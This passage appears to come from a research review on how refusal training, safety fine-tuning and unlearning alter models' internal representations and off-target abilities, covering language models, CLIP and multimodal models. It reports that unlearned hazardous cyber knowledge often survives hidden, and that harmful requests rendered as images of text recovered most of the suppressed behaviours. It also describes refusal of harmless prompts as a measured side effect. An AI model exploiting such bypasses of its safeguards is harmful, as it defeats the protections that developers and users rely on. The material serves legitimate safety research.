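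Interventions give the best evidence that refusal suppresses answers the model could still give. Steering along a refusal direction moved the refusal rate from 0% to 100%, and when refusal was suppressed, the model gave the answer its logits had already favoured. Zahraei and colleagues also took questions that the model answered about one country but refused about another, and copied activations from the answered prompt into the refused one. This changed the decision in 42 of 48 cases, compared with 7 of 48 when they copied in the other direction. They tested this on only one model and 8 of the 29 questions. These tests show that the model had an answer available when it refused, but not whether that answer was as good as before safety training.

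The search for a mechanism inside the models was less successful. An SAE feature in Tulu 3 8B responded to 28.6% of the sensitive questions and none of the benign ones. Removing such a feature shifted the model's predicted answers on average over 30 separately trained SAEs, but the shift was positive in only 16 of them. OLMo and Llama had no comparable feature. Probes for differences between countries did worse in late layers than guessing the average. Zahraei and colleagues read this as a possible reversal of the cultural signal, but an overfitted probe would also do worse, and they had no base model to compare with.

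Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, November 2025) reports similar withholding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy dropped to 48.1% when a preceding sentence suggested that the user would do harm with the answer. Features for harm and refusal interacted to turn the model's attention away from the correct option, and steering against a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This preliminary result is consistent with a gate, but the experiment compared two kinds of prompt in one model, so it can't show what safety training changed.

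### When the order of training matters

Models also decline questions when they don't know the answer, and safety training can disturb this behavior. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three chat models safety training, training to decline questions beyond their knowledge, or both. The table shows accuracy on MMLU and the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the models refused.

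| Further training | Llama 3 8B: MMLU | Llama: refused | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU | Qwen: refused | Gemma 2 9B: MMLU | Gemma: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 26% | 69% | 35% | 71% | 83% |
| Knowledge only | 66% | 60% | 71% | 55% | 65% | 69% |
| Safety only | 57% | 12% | 67% | 20% | 57% | 80% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62% | 15% | 70% | 18% | 70% | 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47% | 75% | 61% | 66% | 60% | 84% |
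| Both mixed together | 55% | 16% | 64% | 22% | 62% | 36% |

Knowledge training followed by safety training left MMLU scores nearly unchanged. When safety training came first, Llama lost 16 points on MMLU, and its score on school maths problems fell from 65.5% to 35.3%. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training first makes the model generally reluctant to answer, and that knowledge training then builds on this reluctance.

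A simpler explanation for the refusals is that the last training stage has the largest effect. The safety data were meant to reduce needless refusals as well as unsafe answers, and Llama and Qwen refused few harmless prompts whenever those data came last. This explanation doesn't account for the MMLU scores, because Llama scored lower after safety training followed by knowledge training than after either kind alone.

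The knowledge-only run is also a partial control because it teaches refusals without safety content, although Son and colleagues did not match the two datasets in size. All three models scored lower on MMLU after safety-only training than after knowledge-only training, so that loss may be specific to the safety data. In maths, all three scored lower after knowledge-only training. Llama's maths score fell from 65.5% to 50.3% after safety training, and anyone who saw only that drop could have mistaken a general effect of refusal training for a side effect of the safety data.

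Safety-only training had a clear off-target effect on trivia. Afterward, Llama refused 32% of TriviaQA questions, up from 17%, and answered 49% correctly, down from 63%. Refusals account for most of that loss, but perhaps not all, because Llama's accuracy on the questions it did answer also fell, from 76% to 72%. In Qwen and Gemma, accuracy on answered questions held steady or rose.

The models' internal representations of the two kinds of refusal overlap considerably. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of matched prompts and found that the directions for declining unsafe and unanswerable questions had a cosine similarity of 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy. This overlap could let safety training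 affect how models respond to ordinary questions. However, the only trained versions they examined internally had received knowledge training first, so these results can't explain why the order of training matters. Each row of the table also appears to come from a single run per model, so the variation between runs is unknown.

### Unlearning that hides and unlearning that wrecks

In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the size of a shift in activations distinguished recoverable from lasting damage. The results also depended heavily on the method. The table gives results for Yi-6B after 100 requests to unlearn computer code and scientific abstracts, all at the same low learning rate, and again after brief retraining on the forgotten material.

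| Method | Accuracy on material to forget (78.9% before) | Accuracy on material to keep (65.5% before) | Both after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the error on the material (gradient ascent) | 9.1% | 6.2% | 80.0%, 65.0% |
| Training on random labels | 0.1% | 0.4% | 80.8%, 65.3% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 51.0% | 52.3% | 82.7%, 65.5% |
| NPO with a penalty for changing other outputs | 77.6% | 64.3% | 83.8%, 65.6% |

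Retraining on forgotten material can teach it again, so the recovery in the first figure is weak evidence that the models had retained it. The second figure is stronger evidence because accuracy on the material to keep recovered almost completely, even though the retraining data did not include it. The models must have retained most of that knowledge while they were scoring close to zero. The last method seems to do little damage mainly because it made the models forget almost nothing.

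To look inside, Xu and colleagues used CKA, measures based on principal components, and Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's output probabilities depend on each weight $\theta_i$:

$$F_i = \text{average of } \left(\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

After a single request, all of these measures stayed close to their original values. They moved further after 100 requests at low learning rates but recovered with retraining. At a learning rate six to ten times as high, CKA stayed low and the activations stayed far from their original values, even after retraining. The Fisher values also shifted permanently towards zero, meaning that many weights had lost their influence on the output.

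Xu and colleagues ran these measures on the material to forget, the material to keep and unrelated text. In the severe cases they found similar patterns on all three, which is strong evidence that the changes spread beyond the material to forget. Four random seeds with shuffled requests add some confidence, because the 95% intervals for the average PCA distance on forgotten material do not overlap between the highest rate (60–206) and the middle one (2–21). CKA close to 1 after a single request is weak reassurance. The paper describes the off-target loss there as 2–5%, but under gradient ascent, accuracy on the material to keep had already dropped by 11.5–16 percentage points.

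Unlearning can have more local effects. When Xu and colleagues restricted updates to the most influential weights, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8% on the target material and from 65.5% to 51.4% on other material. Activations moved about three times as far on target inputs as on off-target ones (26.0 against 8.4). Retraining on unrelated data restored little of the lost performance. They call this loss seemingly irreversible. The "seemingly" is warranted because they did not retrain on any of the forgotten material here, and in their main experiments retraining on as little as a tenth of it restored performance.

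The same experiment shows that no fixed distance separates lost knowledge from hidden knowledge. A milder version of the restricted method moved target activations by 11.8 and resisted this weaker kind of retraining. Ordinary gradient ascent moved them by 11.5, but retraining on the forgotten material fully reversed its effect. An investigator would have to set a separate threshold for each method and each kind of retraining.

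### Low scores with the right answer still on top

Xu and colleagues worked with harmless text. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in public models before and after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge.

On the usual multiple-choice test, WMDP-cyber, some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing among A, B, C and D. According to a Chinese press report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the researchers also removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

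Relying on the multiple-choice score is a serious problem because a model can lose the ability to pick the right letter while still associating the question with its answer. Ranking the right answer first is weaker evidence of usable skill, since ranking one answer above three others is easier than carrying out a task, and the wording of some answers may give them away. A model that never saw the material would show how often this happens, serving the same purpose as the retrained image classifier in *Erased, but Not Gone*. In the other nine models, failure to rank the right answer first doesn't prove that the knowledge was deleted, since disrupted processing would have the same effect.

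The comparison of neurons suggests that the methods hide knowledge in two ways. Some make cybersecurity text act like a backdoor trigger, which disrupts the model's later computation. 凤凰网 reports that the methods that look best on the usual test are of this kind. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, let the model compute the answer much as before but suppress it shortly before the output, partly by strengthening neurons that respond to all kinds of text.

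These two mechanisms need different drift tests. A trigger could have no effect on prompts about recipes or history but still activate on harmless questions about running a network, so near-target prompts are the most important to test. A change involving neurons that respond to all text could affect how the model processes anything it reads, so ordinary off-target text is the more useful check.

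Removing facts cleanly may be hard in any case. The companion post, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the word "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, the researchers had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model got the fact wrong, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). When they interfered with the neurons used to recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead of García Márquez. Unlearning that really deletes a fact could therefore produce a confident wrong answer, and it could easily damage other facts that use the same neurons. Such damage is one possible explanation for losses like those in the MNEME study, where models that underwent unlearning about weapons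 also lost much of their medical knowledge.

### Where the changes stayed local

Wherever researchers checked, the largest internal changes from refusal and preference training occurred on target inputs, and models mostly seem to have kept the knowledge behind the answers they refused. But refusals spread to questions about cultural attitudes and ordinary trivia. The effects of unlearning spread much further, including to unrelated text, when developers used high learning rates or made many unlearning requests. Gentler or more selective unlearning had more limited effects outside the target but often failed to remove the knowledge.

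This contrast may come partly from what researchers test. Unlearning studies routinely test material that the model should keep, because a method that destroys it has failed. Studies of refusal training more often test only safe requests and general benchmarks, which would not have detected the changed ratings of animal minds.

| Study | Models in the comparison | Off-target inputs | Control fine-tune |
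|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Before and after the safety stage (artificial language); pretrained and chat Llama | Safe inputs like those in training | Ordinary instruction training, for the weight changes |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT and DPO versions of three models | Wikipedia text; neurons for other abilities | None, though random neurons served as a control for patching |
| Zahraei and colleagues | Successive training stages and many finished models | Benign survey questions | None |
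| Son and colleagues | Chat models before and after further training | General knowledge, maths and trivia | Partial: refusal training without safety content |
| Xu and colleagues | Before unlearning, after it and after retraining | Material to keep and unrelated text | None, but four seeds |

The missing controls weaken the subtler findings more than the severe ones. In Xu and colleagues' severe cases, accuracy fell to zero and the activations moved more than ten times as far as at the lower learning rates. Ordinary fine-tuning is very unlikely to do that at normal settings, though a control run at the same high learning rate could show how much of the damage comes from the rate alone. Among the subtler findings, the growth in refusals from one OLMo stage to the next and the rise in fiction features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could each come from safety examples or from something else in the training.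 Repeating OLMo's DPO stage with ordinary preference pairs in place of the safety pairs, then asking both versions the same survey questions, would separate the effect of the safety pairs from that of the rest of the stage.

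## What has been found in vision and vision-language models

Refusal training seems to preserve most of a language model's knowledge, but removing unsafe concepts from an image-text model can do far more damage. One such method lowered CLIP's average accuracy on harmless subjects such as flowers, cars and pets by 22 percentage points. Accuracy doesn't directly measure changes in representations, though, and the studies that compare representations directly mostly concern other kinds of training.

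### One space for images and texts

CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which turn a picture and a sentence into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for the mismatched pairs in the same batch. To classify a picture without further training, which is known as zero-shot classification, one embeds a sentence such as "a photo of a tulip" for every class $k$ and compares:

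$$p(k \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\cos(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau\big)$$

where $x$ is the picture, $t_k$ is the sentence for class $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the model prefers the nearest sentence.

Other systems reuse CLIP's encoders and therefore inherit any drift in them. The image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 uses the text encoder to process prompts, and LLaVA, a chatbot that answers questions about pictures, uses the image encoder to process the pictures.

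CLIP's zero-shot answers come almost directly from its final embeddings, so zero-shot accuracy measures the representation more directly than a language benchmark does, since many layers of a language model can lie between a changed activation and the answer. However, zero-shot accuracy measures only where images lie relative to the tested sentences, so it would stay the same if fine-tuning rotated both encoders' outputs in the same way.

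### Safe-CLIP and the cost of redirecting

In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to remove unsafe concepts from such a space. They needed safe and unsafe versions of the same scene, so they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 hand-checked caption pairs to rewrite ordinary captions as violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe ones, then used an image generator to illustrate the results. The resulting dataset has 165,000 sets, each containing a safe picture and caption and an unsafe picture and caption.

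Training then combines two aims. Redirecting losses pull each unsafe item towards its safe partner's place in the reference model, while preserving losses hold safe items where they were. For captions, the simplest loss of each kind is

$$L_{\text{redirect}} = -\cos\big(g_T(t^*),\, g_R(t)\big), \qquad L_{\text{preserve}} = -\cos\big(g_T(t),\, g_R(t)\big)$$

where $t^*$ is the unsafe caption, $t$ is the safe one, and $R$ and $T$ mark the reference and tuned models. The preserving loss is itself a penalty on drift, but only for the kinds of everyday scene in the training captions.

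The method worked fairly well on its targets. With the new text encoder, Stable Diffusion's rate of unsafe images on a set of provocative user prompts fell from 35.7% to 22.2%. General ability appeared to decline moderately. With the new image encoder, LLaVA 1.5 fell from 54.8% to 50.4% on questions about diagrams and from 35.1% to 33.1% on a college-level exam. LLaVA acts like a frozen probe here because it was trained on the old encoder's embeddings, so these declines could mean either that information was lost or that it is now encoded differently.

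Redirecting can disturb safe concepts, partly because many unsafe captions are badly matched with their safe partners. One unsafe caption describes a man stealing from a grocery store's cash register, and its safe partner describes a snowboarder in mid-air. Pulling the first towards the second moves the representation of theft, but it also moves the representations of the store and cash register towards that of a ski slope.

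The other problem is a contrastive loss that Safe-CLIP uses between pictures and captions:

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_T(v_i^*), g_R(t_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(f_T(v_i^*), g_R(t_j))/\tau\big)}$$

Here $v_i^*$ is an unsafe picture, $t_i$ is its assigned safe caption, and the sum runs over all safe captions in the batch. Lowering this loss pushes the picture away from every caption except $t_i$, including captions that describe its harmless content better.

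### Nearer targets in SafeR-CLIP

Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, changed both of these things. For each unsafe caption, they searched the dataset for the safe caption closest to it in the original text encoder. A caption about a gun on a table next to a child, which Safe-CLIP paired with a cake next to some fruit, now gets "A kid sitting at a table with some food". Their new loss also has only one thing to push away from, the unsafe caption itself:

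$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(\cos(f_T(v^*), g_R(t^*)) - \cos(f_T(v^*), g_R(\hat t\,))\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat t$ is the nearest safe caption. Training starts with the pairs that are already close together and adds harder ones later.

The table compares four versions of CLIP. The second is a control that Yousaf and colleagues trained on the safe pairs alone, with only the preserving losses. The last two columns show how often a caption retrieves the right safe picture first on their own test set of 1,000 closely matched safe and unsafe scenes.

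| Model | Average zero-shot accuracy, 11 datasets | Flower species | Safe caption finds its picture | Unsafe caption finds the safe picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 3.8% |
| Safe data only | 67.3% | 60.5% | 78.9% | 4.6% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 43.6% | 76.6% | 35.4% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 52.3% | 81.8% | 79.5% |

The results depend on the choice of off-target inputs. Every fine-tuned model did better than the original on safe captions, presumably because the training data consisted of similar captions, but much worse on flowers, which have nothing to do with nudity or violence.

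The control, trained on safe data alone, lost 7.0 points, compared with 22.1 for Safe-CLIP, so the redirecting accounts for about 15 points of Safe-CLIP's loss. SafeR-CLIP lost 7.1 points more than the control, roughly half of Safe-CLIP's excess. The control isn't a perfect match, because it leaves out the unsafe half of the data and redirects nothing. A closer control would redirect harmless concepts to other harmless concepts, such as bicycles to scooters, to test whether moving any set of concepts causes a loss this large.

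SafeR-CLIP recovered 8.0 points over Safe-CLIP. When Yousaf and colleagues added their changes one at a time, the largest gain came from the new loss (4.2 points), followed by the nearer targets (2.2) and the gradual schedule (1.6). All of these figures come from a single random seed. They also retrained Safe-CLIP themselves, at a tenth of the original learning rate and with smaller batches, so the model that Poppi and colleagues released may score differently.

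The pattern held for a second image-text model, SigLIP, whose average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 71.3% with Safe-CLIP's method and to 76.6% with SafeR-CLIP's.

Neither paper compared the two models' representations with CKA or probes. Yousaf and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to disturbed representations, which is plausible, but they directly measured changes in the weights. SafeR-CLIP's weights stayed closer to the original model's than Safe-CLIP's did, and they hypothesise that this explains its better accuracy.

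### Which measures predict forgetting in CLIP

Weight distance is an unreliable guide. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) tested several drift measures on fine-tuning with no safety content. Xia fine-tuned a small CLIP model in 48 separate runs to recognise either types of land in satellite images or breeds of pet. The runs varied in learning rate, random seed and whether training changed all the image encoder's weights or only a LoRA add-on. Xia measured retention, the share of the model's original zero-shot accuracy that remained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 unrelated classes.

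All the activation measures used about 200 unlabelled images from the training task. CKA, averaged over the layers, had a rank correlation of 0.960 with retention. The correlation was −0.919 for embedding drift (1 minus the cosine similarity between an image's old and new embeddings) and −0.84 for weight change. On 48 further runs with textures and traffic signs, it was 0.952 for CKA and −0.945 for embedding drift.

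Measurements on one kind of picture predicted the loss of ability on quite different ones, which is encouraging for drift testing. CKA after the first of six epochs predicted final retention almost as well as CKA at the end, so a developer could stop a bad run early.

It doesn't show that CKA is the best measure. The 48 runs cover only 16 distinct settings, and a bootstrap over those settings could not distinguish CKA's performance from that of embedding drift or weight change. Among the satellite runs with nearly the best accuracy, selecting by embedding drift gave a run with 56.9% retention and selecting by CKA gave one with 50.1%, compared with 41.2% for a random choice. Learning rates that differ by a factor of more than 30 also inflate the pooled correlation, because they make some runs obviously worse than others. Within a single dataset and training method, CKA's correlation averaged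 0.787.

A CKA value also doesn't show how much accuracy a model has kept. Full fine-tuning on traffic signs gave a higher CKA than full fine-tuning on pets (0.711 versus 0.676) but kept less of the accuracy (7.0% versus 21.8%). The absolute CKA values are probably too high, because they were computed from about 200 pictures with the uncorrected formula.

Weight change failed most clearly when the runs trained different parts of the model. Training only the last block at a high learning rate moved the weights further than full fine-tuning at a lower one, yet it kept 83.8% of the accuracy, while full fine-tuning kept 22.3%. Safe-CLIP and SafeR-CLIP train the same parts of the model, so comparing their weights is fairer, but the comparison is still indirect evidence.

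Xia also found that simply averaging the satellite model's fine-tuned and original weights raised retention from 43.9% to 90.8%, with a satellite accuracy of 94.5%. An obvious next step is to test whether the same averaging would preserve Safe-CLIP's safety.

### Features that change while CKA does not

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* covers a wider range of cases, again without safety training. It uses an SAE trained on the original image embeddings as a fixed dictionary for each later model.

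| Model | CKA with the original | Share of variance the SAE fails to explain | Original features still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 19% |
| Average of original and tuned weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on embedding change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 67% |

The last row matters most for drift testing, because a third of the features in use changed while CKA stayed at 1.00. Some of that turnover may be trivial, since this SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and a tiny change can replace the weakest of them with one that was just below the cutoff. As with Chopra's frozen SAE, a random-noise check would show how many such swaps to expect.

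The paper's claim that ordinary fine-tuning erases about 80% of the semantic concepts is too strong. An unexplained share above 1 means the dictionary no longer fits the embeddings, so its feature counts are weak evidence of what the embeddings contain. The low CKA does show that fine-tuning changed how the pictures are arranged. But a concept could survive in a direction missing from the old dictionary, and checking for that would require a new probe or SAE.

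### Fine-tuning against adversarial images

Adversarial fine-tuning has a different safety aim. It trains the image encoder to classify pictures correctly after an attacker has made tiny changes to their pixels. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, analyse the drift this causes by its direction. Let $\Delta r$ be the difference between the tuned model's embedding of the attacked picture and the original model's embedding of the clean one, both scaled to length 1. If $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the embeddings of two candidate texts, the picture's preference for the first over the second changes by exactly

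$$(s_i - s_j)\cdot \Delta r$$

Suppose a CLIP image embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", and the two text embeddings are 0.6 apart. If the image embedding drifts by 0.04 in the direction from cat to dog, the gap changes by $0.6 \times 0.04 = 0.024$, which is enough to reverse the answer. A drift ten times as long at right angles to that direction leaves the preference between cat and dog unchanged. CLIP's text encoder supplies the directions that affect the answer, whereas finding the directions that later layers use in a language model takes causal experiments.

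Some earlier methods penalise drift equally in all directions, using $\|\Delta r\|^2$. Others keep the model's predictions over a list of texts close to the original's, which protects the directions between those texts but not concepts missing from the list. Cui and colleagues instead make small changes to the input embeddings of known texts, measure the directions in which the text encoder's output moves, and penalise drift most along those directions.

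One study trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and tested on 16 datasets. The original CLIP correctly classified 65.6% of clean pictures and 0.35% of attacked ones. TeCoA, an earlier method, raised accuracy on attacked pictures to 26.3% but lowered it on clean ones to 49.2%. The study's new method reached 59.6% on clean pictures and 35.1% on attacked ones.

Part of that recovery comes from ImageNet, where the new method beat the original CLIP by 9 points on clean pictures. Excluding ImageNet, average clean accuracy fell from about 66% to 59%. On satellite images, it fell from 43.7% to between 11% and 23% under every method compared. These are large losses on tasks the fine-tuning didn't target, but the table includes no model fine-tuned only on clean ImageNet pictures, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the adversarial part of the training. The drift $\Delta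 r$ has a similar problem because it combines the change in the model with the change in the picture. Feeding both models the same clean picture would isolate the change in the model.

### Unlearning in image classifiers

The standard for judging unlearning, as in *Erased, but Not Gone*, is a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten data. Matching that model can require more than a small change to the original model's representations. But changing them as much as possible isn't better, because a model that never saw a picture of a tiger would still learn about stripes and fur from other animals.

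Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used this standard to re-examine eight unlearning methods. They removed 100 random classes, none related to safety, from a ResNet-50 classifier trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Retraining took over three days, compared with about half an hour for the fastest methods. The bird column in the table shows how often the species in a picture could be identified from the picture's five nearest neighbours in the model's representation, on a separate dataset of 200 birds.

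| Model | Accuracy, forgotten classes | Accuracy, kept classes | Bird species | CKA with the retrained model, bird pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 80.1% | 43.4% | 0.82 |
| Retrained without the classes | 0.0% | 76.0% | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 10.4% | 0.10 |
| Random labels | 6.3% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 0.06 |
| SalUn (changes only influential weights) | 10.4% | 19.7% | 8.0% | 0.08 |
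| Pseudo-labels (next most likely kept class) | 1.0% | 79.5% | 43.3% | 0.85 |
| DUCK (moves pictures to the nearest wrong class) | 0.9% | 74.6% | 39.0% | 0.83 |

Gradient ascent, random labels and SalUn severely damaged the model's representations. Across three test datasets, their CKA with the retrained model's representations was only 0.05–0.10. Accuracy on the kept classes had also collapsed, so the damage was detectable without CKA.

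With the pseudo-label method, accuracy on both forgotten and kept classes looks almost ideal, but the model's representation hardly differs from the original's. Kim, Cha and Kim found that changing only the final layer, which turns the representation into class scores, gave much the same result for many of the methods. This is similar to a language model keeping its knowledge but learning not to give the answer.

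They also stress that every method left the model closer to the original than to the retrained one. This is a harsh test, because an unlearned model starts as a copy of the original, whereas the retrained model comes from a separate training run, and two such runs differ even on identical data. Training a second original from another seed would show how much of the gap between 0.85 and 1.00 is due to chance. The bird scores are better evidence, because retraining lowered them by 6.5 points and pseudo-labelling by 0.1, though this comparison also rests on one retrained model.

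Removing random classes is a weak test because similar classes usually remain. Removing the classes closest to those in the test dataset made the original and retrained models differ more. As the number of forgotten classes rose from 100 to 300, the output scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high, but the scores based on representations fell.

### Unlearning across text and images

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning through one kind of input, text or images, carries over to the other in three models that combine the two differently. LLaVA-1.5 converts image features directly into tokens for its language model, InstructBLIP first compresses each picture into 32 tokens, and IDEFICS adds layers throughout its language model to process the picture. The training raised the model's error on harmful answers, taught it to refuse,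 and penalised changes to its outputs on ordinary inputs.

Unlearning from text transferred well to images, with fewer than 5% of harmful requests delivered as images still succeeding in any of the models. Unlearning from images transferred less reliably to text. LLaVA still gave harmful answers to 10 of 72 text prompts, IDEFICS to 7 and InstructBLIP to 2, according to an automatic safety classifier.

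Not all of those prompts are clearly harmful. One is a near-target question about the materials required for controlled demolitions in mining, which a good model might answer. A lower success rate on such prompts could partly reflect excessive refusals.

The text unlearning also proved shallow. When Balaji and colleagues rendered harmful requests as images of text in various styles, they recovered up to 58–69% of the suppressed behaviours. They also report a 19.2% success rate for such attacks before applying their own remedy. The figures may differ because they used two scoring methods, one of which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, even if it is nonsense.

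The effect on off-target ability depended on the model. After unlearning from images, LLaVA's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures hardly changed (75.9% to 75.3%), but that of IDEFICS halved, from 24% to 12%. When training was restricted to the 30% of components with the most influence across the two kinds of input, IDEFICS scored 31.7%, higher than before unlearning, and no harmful text prompt succeeded. The loss of accuracy in IDEFICS was therefore avoidable.

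Balaji and colleagues use CKA to examine why the unlearning is shallow. Whether CKA can detect a change depends on where it is measured. In these transfer experiments, they froze the vision encoder and trained only add-ons inside the language model. The encoder's activations for a given picture therefore cannot change, so CKA there must be 1 even if the chatbot's answers change. A drift test has to measure the image tokens' activations in the language model's layers. Even there, a constant shift towards refusal would leave CKA at 1.

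### How images differ from language

The large losses in CLIP are probably due largely to the training objective. Safe-CLIP is designed to change the representation itself, whereas refusal training only has to change a response. CLIP also has no later stage that could learn to suppress an unsafe match instead. Image researchers also have better reference points for comparison, because they can retrain a classifier without the forgotten data in days. Doing the same for a large language model would mean repeating its pretraining.

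Researchers have mostly applied these measures to models without safety training. Poppi and colleagues compared Safe-CLIP with ESD, a method that fine-tunes Stable Diffusion to erase nudity, but only by counting unsafe images. *Focus-N-Fix* likewise judged side effects by scoring finished pictures. A representation test for an image generator would need care because the generator builds a picture from noise in many steps, and two models soon have different half-finished pictures. Giving both models the same noisy picture at each step would solve this, much as teacher forcing does for text.

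CLIP would be the easier place to start, since Poppi and colleagues have released their trained models. One could run frozen and fresh probes for flower species on Safe-CLIP and on a control trained only on safe data. If a fresh probe does about as well on Safe-CLIP as on the original CLIP, Safe-CLIP's image embeddings still distinguish the species, and much of its lost accuracy comes from image and text embeddings that match less well than before.
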